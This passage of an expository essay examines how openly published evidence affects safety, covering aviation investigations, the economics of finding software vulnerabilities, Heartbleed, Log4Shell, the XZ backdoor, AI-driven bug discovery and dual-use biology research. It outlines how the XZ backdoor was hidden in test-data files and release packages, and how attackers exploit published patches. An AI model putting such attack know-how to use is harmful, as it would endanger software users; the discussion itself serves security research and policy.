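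Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years, an extraordinary rate for a single modern airliner, though the FAA could argue that its estimate assumed no change and a fix was only months away. Even at that rate, the chance of another crash within five months would be only about one in eight, and the real chance should have been much lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet. Either the FAA was very unlucky or its estimate was much too low. The weak part of its case was the belief that pilots would cope, which a 2012 test in Boeing's files contradicted.

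Feedback failed twice. The warning never reached the regulator before the first crash. Investigators identified the software's role soon after that crash, but the FAA issued an instruction to pilots when it could have grounded the fleet. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

### The Potomac collision

The airliner and the Army helicopter that collided over the Potomac in January 2025 were using routes that came very close to each other. A helicopter flying at its maximum permitted height along the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner landing on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (AIN, 2026) quotes the board's finding of probable cause, which includes the FAA's placement of the helicopter route so near a runway approach.

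The danger had been visible in the records for years. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights from October 2021 to December 2024, and that airliners and helicopters passed close to each other 15,214 times, or once for every 62 flights. A pass counted as close if the aircraft were within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these passes were probably harmless, but in 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

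Most of the data went unused. The FAA system behind this count was also designed to flag risky events automatically, and it produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. They mostly checked for rule violations, and often there were none, because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for avoiding an airliner they said they could see.

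Controllers received too many warnings as well. In the half hour before the collision, an automatic conflict alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Homendy cites research finding that 81–87% of alerts are nuisance alerts. The alert for the two aircraft that collided sounded about 20 seconds before impact. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and they said they could.

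Some tower controllers understood the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that higher management never explained why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, saying such markings were for hazards on the ground.

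The Army knew even less. It didn't take part in ASIAS or collect flight data from its helicopters that would have shown how often they flew above the permitted height. Pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Many helicopter crews never learned that they had set off collision alarms in nearby airliners. When one civilian operator found out, it changed its procedures.

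Feedback failed here mainly between the people who understood the hazard and the people who could change the route. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley had found that airlines learn from near misses only when the danger is obvious, and thousands of close passes without a collision may have made the practice look safe. Investigators call this normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from the rules because nothing bad has happened yet. The collision-free record seems weak evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, 39 months without a collision are compatible with an underlying rate of almost one a year. The airport's longer history lowers that upper limit.

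The FAA closed the dangerous part of the route within two months of the crash, but had not done so in the twelve years after the 2013 near miss. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including that the FAA create a public database of close encounters between aircraft. Outsiders could then ask why a route had so many close encounters, though the FAA would still have to act on the answer.

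### The UPS crash at Louisville

In November 2025, an engine came off a UPS aircraft, and fifteen people died, twelve of them on the ground. The engine hung from a mount containing a spherical bearing, a metal ball inside a ring. NTSB engineers found that the ring had broken in two. Fatigue cracks covered about 75% of the broken surface and had started at a groove that was part of the ring's design.

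Boeing, which took over the MD-11 aircraft when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known for years that these rings could break. In 2008 it told airlines about the fractures, according to Cargo Facts, and in 2011 it issued a revised letter describing a new bearing without the groove. By then there had been four failures on three aircraft, all starting at the groove. Boeing concluded that a broken ring wouldn't endanger a flight. It recommended the new bearing as a replacement but didn't rule out fitting another of the old type.

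The inspection it described normally had mechanics look at the mount every five years to see whether the ring was sticking out of its housing. The ring sticks out only after it has broken in two, so one that was three-quarters cracked could have passed.

McDonnell Douglas had treated the danger as more serious in an earlier bulletin. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the 1980 bulletin called failures of this ring a "safety of flight condition". It came out a year after an American Airlines DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. American's mechanics had removed the engine to inspect that same bearing, and it came off in flight because they had damaged its mount with a forklift while putting it back.

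The NTSB hadn't announced a cause when it held a hearing on the crash in May 2026, and it was still examining how UPS had used Boeing's letter. If the bearing caused the crash, the safety process failed at a different step than it did before the Potomac collision. Airlines had reported the fractures, and the maker had traced them to the groove and designed a better part. But Boeing misjudged what a fracture could lead to, so the better part remained optional. Within days of the crash, the FAA grounded every MD-11 until its operator had inspected it.

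### When the published evidence contained too much

In the Louisville investigation, openness also conflicted with the privacy of the people on the recordings. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, so it publishes transcripts. Homendy has said that the law protects privacy and the integrity of investigations, and respects victims' families.

In May 2026 the board published thousands of pages about the crash. They included a spectrogram, an image of the frequencies in a sound recording, which investigators had made while trying to identify a high-pitched ringing on the cockpit recording. Scott Manley, an engineer who makes online videos, realised that people might be able to turn the image back into sound (Spokane Public Radio, *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, 2026). John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio,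 did it in about ten minutes with an AI coding tool. He kept the result to himself, but others posted theirs online. The sound was an approximation, though it came from the real recording. It covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, including the pilots' voices (Skores, *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit*, 2026).

The NTSB closed public access to all its investigation files while it looked for similar images. By 30 May it had restored access to most of them, including the Louisville file, and was still reviewing 41. The interruption was short and probably did little harm to safety. But the board had published such images for years without knowing that they contained recoverable speech, and it may now have to withhold more technical evidence. Outsiders like Manley would then have less material for checking how investigators interpret a sound, though they would still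 have the transcripts.

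## Whether open inspection finds flaws in software

Scott Manley could study the sound of the Louisville crash because the NTSB had published its evidence. Software developers can publish much more. If they release a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, outsiders can search all of it for mistakes at almost no cost. Open exposure should therefore work better for software than for almost anything else.

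In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy knew how their cipher worked, so that only the key had to stay secret. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher. Kerckhoffs's advice describes what a good cipher should withstand, and it doesn't depend on anyone studying the cipher and improving it.

The programmer Eric Raymond made that stronger claim about software in the late 1990s, when he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after the founder of the free operating system Linux. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), quotes a longer version, in which enough testers and co-developers will quickly understand almost any problem, and someone will see how to fix it.

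Raymond was writing about bugs of every kind, most of which annoy somebody, but a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) often annoys nobody. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), repeats the common view that people usually have to look for vulnerabilities deliberately, because normal use doesn't trigger them. The people who look include attackers as well as those who want the flaws fixed.

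### Why openness might help both sides equally

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), asked whether published code helps attackers or defenders more. He used a standard model of how software improves with testing. Each bug i has its own rate E_i, the chance that an hour of testing will reveal it. After t hours, the chance that nobody has found it yet is e^(−E_i t). Adding up the remaining bugs gives the rate at which someone will find the next one:

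Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t

K depends on the initial quality of the code. Littlewood and Strigini also observed that the remaining bugs get rarer. Here, doubling the total testing only halves the rate.

Suppose the time needed to find a program's next flaw is about equal to the time already spent testing it. If testers who can read the source have spent 10,000 hours on a program, an attacker who can also read it will need about 10,000 hours to find the next flaw. Now suppose the company keeps the source secret from testers and attackers alike, which makes every bug five times harder to find. Its 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would have with the source, so an attacker with the source would find the next flaw in about 2,000 hours. Without it, the attacker needs five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours. Secrecy leaves more bugs in the program but makes each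 one harder to find, and the two effects cancel.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* assumes that a program has enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, the bugs are independent of one another, people come across them at random, and the maker fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson didn't conclude that the choice between open and closed software makes no difference. He compares his result to a theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. Real auctions of mobile phone licences raised huge sums in Britain and very little in the Netherlands, but the theorem helps economists see which conditions to check.

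Software makers often don't fix a flaw when they learn of it. IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating system only the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

Bugs can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. For about twenty years, few people outside the payments industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. Obscurity had long protected the processors, but it had also kept away people who might have exposed their weaknesses before banks everywhere depended on them.

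People also choose where to look for flaws. Volunteers mostly fix the failures that irritate them, and Anderson doubts that they would read Linux's smartcard software as closely as an enemy government might. Attackers who have the source code can see which parts are new, and most bugs are in new code.

Other departures from the model favour openness. Programmers may take more care when they know that strangers will read their work, and users of free software may report problems more readily. Anderson offers rough evidence from the early 2000s, when researchers and users reported about fifty vulnerabilities a year in each of Windows and Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so on his model it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. The inference is loose because most users don't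 usefully test software, and the number of reports also depends on how many experts are looking.

Anderson's most worrying example applies to open and closed software alike. A program has a million bugs, each so rare that it takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, so there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

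### Whether old code gets safer

A real program may have far fewer flaws than that. If it has few flaws and people keep removing them, people should find flaws in its old code less often over time.

Rescorla used a public database of vulnerabilities to test whether the rate of discovery falls as software ages. He followed four operating systems from their release, two of them open (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and two closed (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1). None showed a clear fall. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which programmers had introduced them, and of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear fall. Even when he analysed the data in the way most favourable to a decline, he estimated that finding half the flaws in a program would take roughly three years. He couldn't rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate, as they would if the supply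 were practically unlimited.

His data were poor, as he admitted. The database often didn't record which version of a program first contained a flaw, and he had only 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied a single system more carefully. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and used its public record of changes to trace each vulnerability by hand to the version where it first appeared.

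Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 87 of which had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models on the reports. Only one fitted acceptably, and its rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, much like Anderson's K/t. They estimated from it that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end of the study.

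This is the best evidence that inspection improves software, but the improvement was slow. Half of the old flaws that people found took more than 2.6 years to emerge, even though the developers had already audited the system carefully. The study also didn't measure how many people were looking, so reports could have fallen because interest in the old code fell, even if the code hadn't improved. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that in two of three projects, including Mozilla, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities changed in proportion to the number of fixes. More workers may find more flaws, but the discovery of more flaws may also bring in workers.

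In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. If so, programs become safer mainly because people repair old code, and each large addition of new code partly reverses the improvement.

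Other estimates also show flaws lasting for years. GitHub, the largest host of open source projects, found that vulnerabilities in them went undetected for four years on average, according to Nixon Peabody's *Open source software development does not ensure quick security fixes* (2020). In 2022, Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar average overall, with about two years for Chromium, the open project behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. These averages cover only flaws that people eventually found, so the average for all flaws is probably longer.

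A new program can also seem safer than it is in its early months. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the time from a version's release to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability, and described a quiet "honeymoon" at the beginning. Attackers have to learn how a program works before they can find its flaws, so a quiet start may show only that nobody knows it well yet.

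### Whether finding a flaw prevents an attack

Even if inspection finds flaws, it makes people safer only if it prevents more attacks than it causes. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it while most users still have the old version. Rescorla compared the harm in two cases. If a well-meaning researcher discloses the flaw, public attacks follow at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, there may never be any attack. But with probability p an attacker finds the same flaw, uses it secretly at a cost of C_priv, and the public attacks follow once the secret is out. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

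p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the public attacks would do 100 units of damage and the secret ones 10, p must be above 91%. If secret attackers choose their targets so well that they do 300 units of damage, p only has to be above 25%.

The answer depends mostly on p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, and Rescorla thought it was small. He reasoned that if discoveries never slow down, the pool of flaws must be enormous, so two people are unlikely to find the same one. Christopher Cramer (2004) objected on the Bugtraq security mailing list that this ignores how people discover vulnerabilities. The objection seems fair, because after someone demonstrates a new kind of attack, many experts look for the same mistake in the same places, as they did with the cash machine processors. Rescorla accepted that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find. He also said that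 his argument didn't extend to research into new kinds of vulnerability, and that faster patching would make disclosure more worthwhile.

His argument includes an asymmetry between open and closed software that Anderson's model leaves out. A company that keeps its code secret can fix a flaw in a routine update without announcing it, although attackers may compare the old and new versions to work out what changed. An open project generally has to fix the flaw in public.

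### How many people look, and who they are

In an email exchange that Simon (2004) quotes, Rescorla also asked why obvious errors survive for years in popular programs if two people who read the same code would find the same bugs. One possible answer is that hardly anyone reads the code. Raymond's law depends on having enough readers, and the number of people who could read a program is a poor guide to how many do.

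Meneely and Williams tested the law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Meneely later added PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic. In these projects, files that six or more developers had changed were more likely to have a vulnerability discovered after release. He offers "too many cooks in the kitchen" as an explanation, since developers who each know a little about a file may leave gaps between them.

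But the people who edit a file aren't the same as the people who inspect it, and developers probably edit the most complicated files most often. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) measured inspection more directly in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*. They examined 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, in which developers check one another's changes, and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files reviewed by more developers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size.

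The extra reviewers probably didn't create the flaws. Risky code may attract more reviewers, just as sicker patients see more specialists. The other finding does count against Raymond, because files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for vulnerabilities. A few reviewers with that experience may be more useful than many without it.

Payment can attract such people. Many companies and open source projects offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied 35 bounty programmes and found that the longer a researcher searched the same program, the lower their chance of finding another flaw, so researchers tended to move to newly opened programmes. They advised companies to recruit as many different searchers as they could. This supports a narrower version of Raymond's law, in which new searchers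 help more than the same searchers looking for longer. Anderson similarly notes that a program can seem very reliable to one tester, while the next quickly finds several bugs.

### What readers missed in Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ

By Raymond's reasoning, public inspection should have protected OpenSSL. It's free, anyone can read its code, and a large share of the world's websites used it to encrypt passwords and payments. In April 2014 its developers disclosed a flaw known as Heartbleed. A computer could ask a server to send back a short message while claiming that the message was much longer, and the server would fill the rest of its reply with whatever was next to the message in memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. The code didn't check the claimed length against the actual one. Many programmers could have recognised this mistake, but it had been in released versions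 for about two years.

Very few people were reading OpenSSL's code. A handful of developers, mostly volunteers, maintained it with little money, while the companies that relied on it assumed that somebody else was checking, which is an ordinary free-rider problem. Heartbleed is also evidence against a very small p in Rescorla's formula, because a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently at around the same time.

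Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a different kind of oversight, because the software was doing what its developers had designed it to do. Log4j is a free tool that thousands of Java programs use to record events. One of its features let a logged message contain an instruction to look something up, possibly on another computer. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login box, and the server that logged it might fetch and run the attacker's code. Someone checking the code for mistakes could have read the feature and approved it, since seeing the danger required asking who might control the logged text.

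One of the people trusted to inspect XZ, a widely used set of file-compression tools, sabotaged it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for more than two years and became a maintainer, with the authority to approve changes and publish releases. XZ's original maintainer was overworked, and other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, had pressed him to accept help. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden backdoor, a deliberate way in for the attacker. Most of it was in files that looked like test data, and the step that activated it was only in the downloadable packages, not in the public code that reviewers normally read.

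In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second longer than it should. He investigated and found a backdoor in XZ Utils before it reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems. Openness helped, since Freund could inspect the software and publish what he found within days. But nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code, and a more careful attacker might not have slowed the logins. Openness also helped the attacker, who spent years earning trust as a contributor to the project.

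### AI systems as readers

More money has gone into inspecting OpenSSL since Heartbleed, yet old flaws are still turning up. In January 2026 its developers fixed twelve vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all twelve. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. OpenBSD is known for careful auditing, yet the flaw had been present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

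By Anthropic's own counts, its model found vulnerabilities much faster than people fixed them. Human experts had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found didn't yet have a patch. These figures describe the first weeks, so the share with a patch should have risen since. Even so, somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and for much open source software that person is a volunteer.

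The same maintainers also have to deal with worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of the security reports the project had received that year were "AI slop", and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. People can now produce a convincing report about a nonexistent flaw in a few minutes, while the project's security team may need hours to refute it. If checking each report takes two hours of the team's time, a 5% success rate means forty hours for each real flaw. The project's bounty for finding flaws made this worse by rewarding anyone who sent enough guesses, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

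Stenberg doesn't object to AI tools as such. In autumn 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a long list of possible problems found with AI tools, which led to about fifty fixes, most of them for ordinary bugs. Rogers knew how to use the tools and which results were worth sending. Curl had few people who could tell a real flaw from an invented one, and their time was limited.

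## What happens after a flaw or a hazard is published

Once a team like curl's has confirmed a flaw, somebody has to decide whom to tell and when. The finder can publish everything at once, which security specialists call full disclosure. Users can then protect themselves immediately, for example by switching off the affected feature, but attackers learn about the flaw at the same time. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker may do nothing. Anderson's team found that makers can also waste the time a long deadline gives them.

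Some who find a flaw tell neither the maker nor the public. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Windows for spying for more than five years before it told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen tool for exploiting the flaw. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom. Rescorla's case for silence depended on others being unlikely to discover the same flaw, but they can also learn of it through theft. Microsoft's patch was two months old when WannaCry spread, so most of the victims were people who hadn't installed it.

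### Whether publication hurries the makers

Supporters of full disclosure argue that makers fix flaws faster when the public knows about them. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested this in a 2010 paper, using a public database and records from CERT, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to makers and later publishes them. They estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For a maker with a 1% chance of releasing one each day, that would cut the typical wait from about 69 days to 27.

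The flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest, since nobody chose them at random. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalysed the data, dates the data to 2001–2003 and plots how long flaws in each group went without a patch. The plot could mislead if people tend to report the most serious flaws privately, because makers would probably patch those quickly anyway. The data also can't show whether the patches were any good or whether users installed them.

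Publishing a working attack goes further than describing a flaw. TMCnet (2020) carried a press release from Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first. Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, had analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used, and concluded that releasing attack code before a patch existed did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. Disclosure may still speed up patches if the prospect of publicity is enough to prompt a company to act, in which case adding a working attack mostly helps attackers. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu had argued in an earlier theoretical paper that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is the best policy, and that a well-chosen deadline makes companies release patches sooner.

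### What attackers do with the news

A patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it, but anyone can study it to see what the maker changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, modelled the attacker's decision. Leaving out the small cost of each attempt, an attack is worth developing if

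κ × ρ × n × (1 − θ) > C

κ is the number of machines the attacker can try, n is the share of them running the faulty program, θ is the share of those whose owners have patched them, ρ is what each break-in is worth, and C is the cost of developing the attack.

Suppose an attacker can try a million machines, a tenth of them run the flawed program, and each break-in is worth $1. Before anyone has patched, the attack is worth $100,000, so nobody will bother if it costs $150,000 to develop. If the maker then releases a patch that shows where the mistake was, and the cost falls to $20,000, the attack is profitable until 80% of owners have installed the patch. The slower owners are worse off than if the maker had stayed silent, as long as no attacker would have found the flaw without the patch.

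To observe real attacks, Arora and his colleagues used 14 honeypots, computers that nobody uses for real work, so that any attempt to break in stands out. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public list and counted the attacks on each in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret during the earlier periods, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after publication. They compared the change in attacks on a flaw with the change in attacks on other flaws over the same weeks. They also compared the average number of attacks on the same flaw while it was secret, public or patched. The table gives the change in attacks per machine per day.

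| What changed | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody published a secret flaw, with no patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The maker patched a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publication and patch came together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publishing a flaw attracts attacks, but their results conflict on whether patching a known flaw reduces them. A third analysis, which allowed for the time since publication, found that patching did reduce attacks. But its model also predicted about 35 attacks a day on each machine a year after a flaw was published without a patch, whereas the honeypots recorded an average of 0.45 a day on public, unpatched flaws, so it's hard to put much weight on it. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws could have driven the results. Honeypots also miss attackers who go after a particular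 organisation, and nobody loses anything when an attacker breaks into one, so the study couldn't measure damage.

The timing fits the model better. Attackers took an average of 40 days to first try to exploit a flaw published without a patch, and 16 days when it was published with one. They could evidently learn something from the patch.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used far more data. Their summary for an LSE blog describes 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more firms than attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. They also ended sooner, so the total number of attacks was about the same. The difference in how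 fast attacks spread was larger when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when defenders are busy.

Mitra and Ransbotham interpret the earlier end of the attacks as a sign that full disclosure also made firms protect themselves sooner. They may be right, but attackers who start early may also run out of new targets early. The firms were all paying a company to monitor their networks, so they were probably better defended than most. An alert records an attempted attack, whether or not it succeeded. Detection systems also mostly recognise attacks that somebody has already described, so if full disclosure led to earlier descriptions, some of the apparent acceleration was only earlier detection.

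Many of the flaws that attackers use now seem to be under attack by the time they are published. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, listed nearly 900 flaws for which it first had evidence of attacks in 2025. Attackers had used about 29% of them on or before the day of publication, up from 24% the year before. Publication can have done little to start those attacks, though it may have brought in more attackers, and defenders badly needed the news. The great majority of flaws had no known attacks and aren't in these figures, so the chance that a newly published flaw is already under attack is far below 29%.

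### The owners who hadn't patched

Readers of OpenSSL's code missed the Heartbleed flaw for two years, and its developers then had to publish it in a hurry. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's core team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish company, also found the flaw a day later, and when OpenSSL's developers heard that two groups had it, they decided to release the fix. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, lists who had heard beforehand. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver many other companies' websites, had already patched. Ubuntu, Cisco and others learned of the flaw on 7 April, the same day as the public and attackers.

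The researchers saw the first attack on the networks they were watching less than 22 hours after the flaw was published. They found no attempts from before publication in their stored traffic, though it covered only some periods and a few networks. All but five of the hundred most popular websites had patched within a day. Smaller sites were slower, and patching levelled off after about two weeks. Nearly two months after publication, 3% of the sites using HTTPS among the top million were still vulnerable.

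In an experiment three weeks after publication, Durumeric and his colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and looked up the contact address for each network. They excluded devices such as routers, whose owners often had no way to patch them, which left more than 4,600 contacts responsible for about 150,000 machines. They randomly split the contacts into two groups and emailed the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to patching instructions.

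| | Emailed on 28 April | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun patching after one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun patching after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The email therefore raised the share who had started patching by 12.7 percentage points, or 47%. Because the split was random, this is much stronger evidence than any comparison between published and secret flaws. But contacts counted as having started patching once a single machine on their list was no longer vulnerable, even if they had a thousand machines.

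Both groups' patching rates later reached about 57%, but by then the second group had received the emails too, so the experiment can't show whether the emails led more people to patch or only led them to patch sooner.

All 17 recipients who answered a survey by Durumeric and his colleagues had already known about Heartbleed and done something about it. They usually explained that their organisation didn't directly control the remaining vulnerable machines or that its own scan had missed them. It was useful for them to learn which machines were still vulnerable, and general publicity couldn't supply that information. In a later experiment, described in a University of Maryland talk announcement, researchers varied the recipients and the wording of the messages. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's own contact worked best of the methods they tried.

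Installing the patch wasn't always enough, because attackers might already have copied a site's encryption key. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after publication, only 10% replaced their certificates (the files browsers use to verify a site's key) within the next month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen.

Some owners leave published flaws unpatched for years. In eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later*, Hewlett-Packard attributes 44% of breaches to flaws that were two to four years old and had patches available. Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java software, reported in late 2025 that about 13% of that year's Log4j downloads were still versions vulnerable to Log4Shell, four years after the fix. Not every download ends up in a running system that an attacker can reach, but these downloads do show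 that people are still adding the flaw to new software.

### Where the software lesson applies

Publication helped defenders against Heartbleed because the fix was simple and anyone could copy it for free. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then AI governance researchers at Oxford, asked whether AI researchers could adopt the norms of computer security. They concluded that AI researchers couldn't assume publication would favour defence.

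By their test, publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge some other way and have the skill and equipment to use it. It helps defenders if enough people can work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way for someone with one ordinary key to a building to work out its master key. Locksmiths were angry, although some of them had known the method for decades, as presumably had some burglars. Publication probably helped a few thieves and many building managers, but locks can't be updated like software, so the managers had to pay for new ones or accept the risk.

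The law professor Peter Swire had proposed a similar theory in 2004. He wanted to reconcile the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". He argued that each is right in some circumstances, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
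| **Helps defenders a lot** | Publish, as with open source software | Share with a trusted group |
| **Helps defenders little** | Publishing does no great harm | Keep it secret, as armies do |

Swire also explained that secrets last longer in some fields than in others, depending on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time, whether they talk to each other, and whether defenders can change the defence afterwards. A pit covered with leaves catches the first intruder, but it won't catch the second if the first survives and tells him about it. An attacker can buy a copy of a program and try to break it a million times at home, so software makers can't rely on a hidden weakness staying hidden. Somebody trying to get past the guards at a military base has far fewer chances.

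Swire's model better explains how long a secret will last, and Shevlane and Dafoe's better explains whether defenders can use what they learn. In their LSE summary, Mitra and Ransbotham asked whether a scientist who discovers a way to create a deadly disease should publish it, and pointed out that poorer and less sophisticated people may suffer most from such a decision. Journals had already twice faced the question of whether to publish such a discovery.

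### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001 Australian scientists reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had accidentally made a more dangerous form of mousepox while trying to develop a contraceptive to control mice. The altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and most countries had stopped vaccinating against it.

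The scientists said they wanted to warn people that such a thing was possible. Defenders of publication added that vaccine researchers needed to know, and that earlier papers had already pointed in this direction, so a capable attacker could have reached the same result. Critics replied that the scientists could have given the warning without publishing the methods. They also thought it mattered that the paper showed the idea worked, which an attacker would otherwise have had to find out.

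By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the case for full publication was weak because it offered defenders little. Nobody knew whether the result applied to smallpox, but if it did, the existing vaccine might fail, and there was no approved drug to use instead until US regulators approved the first in 2018. The strongest argument for publication was that attackers gained little from the paper, because much of the knowledge was already public and very few people could have obtained smallpox.

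The second dispute began in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo had each produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors tend to miss mild cases. Both groups had submitted papers, one to *Science* and the other to *Nature*.

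In December 2011 a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials would give those details to scientists who needed them. In Swire's table, this is sharing with a trusted group. But officials had no working system for deciding who qualified, and freedom-of-information and export laws made it hard to build one quickly. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both were published in full by the end of June.

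The supporters argued mainly that publication would help surveillance, because scientists who knew which changes made the virus spread could look for them in samples from birds and patients and start preparing vaccines sooner. Two laboratories had also reached similar results at about the same time, which suggested that secrecy wouldn't last, much as two independent discoveries forced the early release of the Heartbleed fix.

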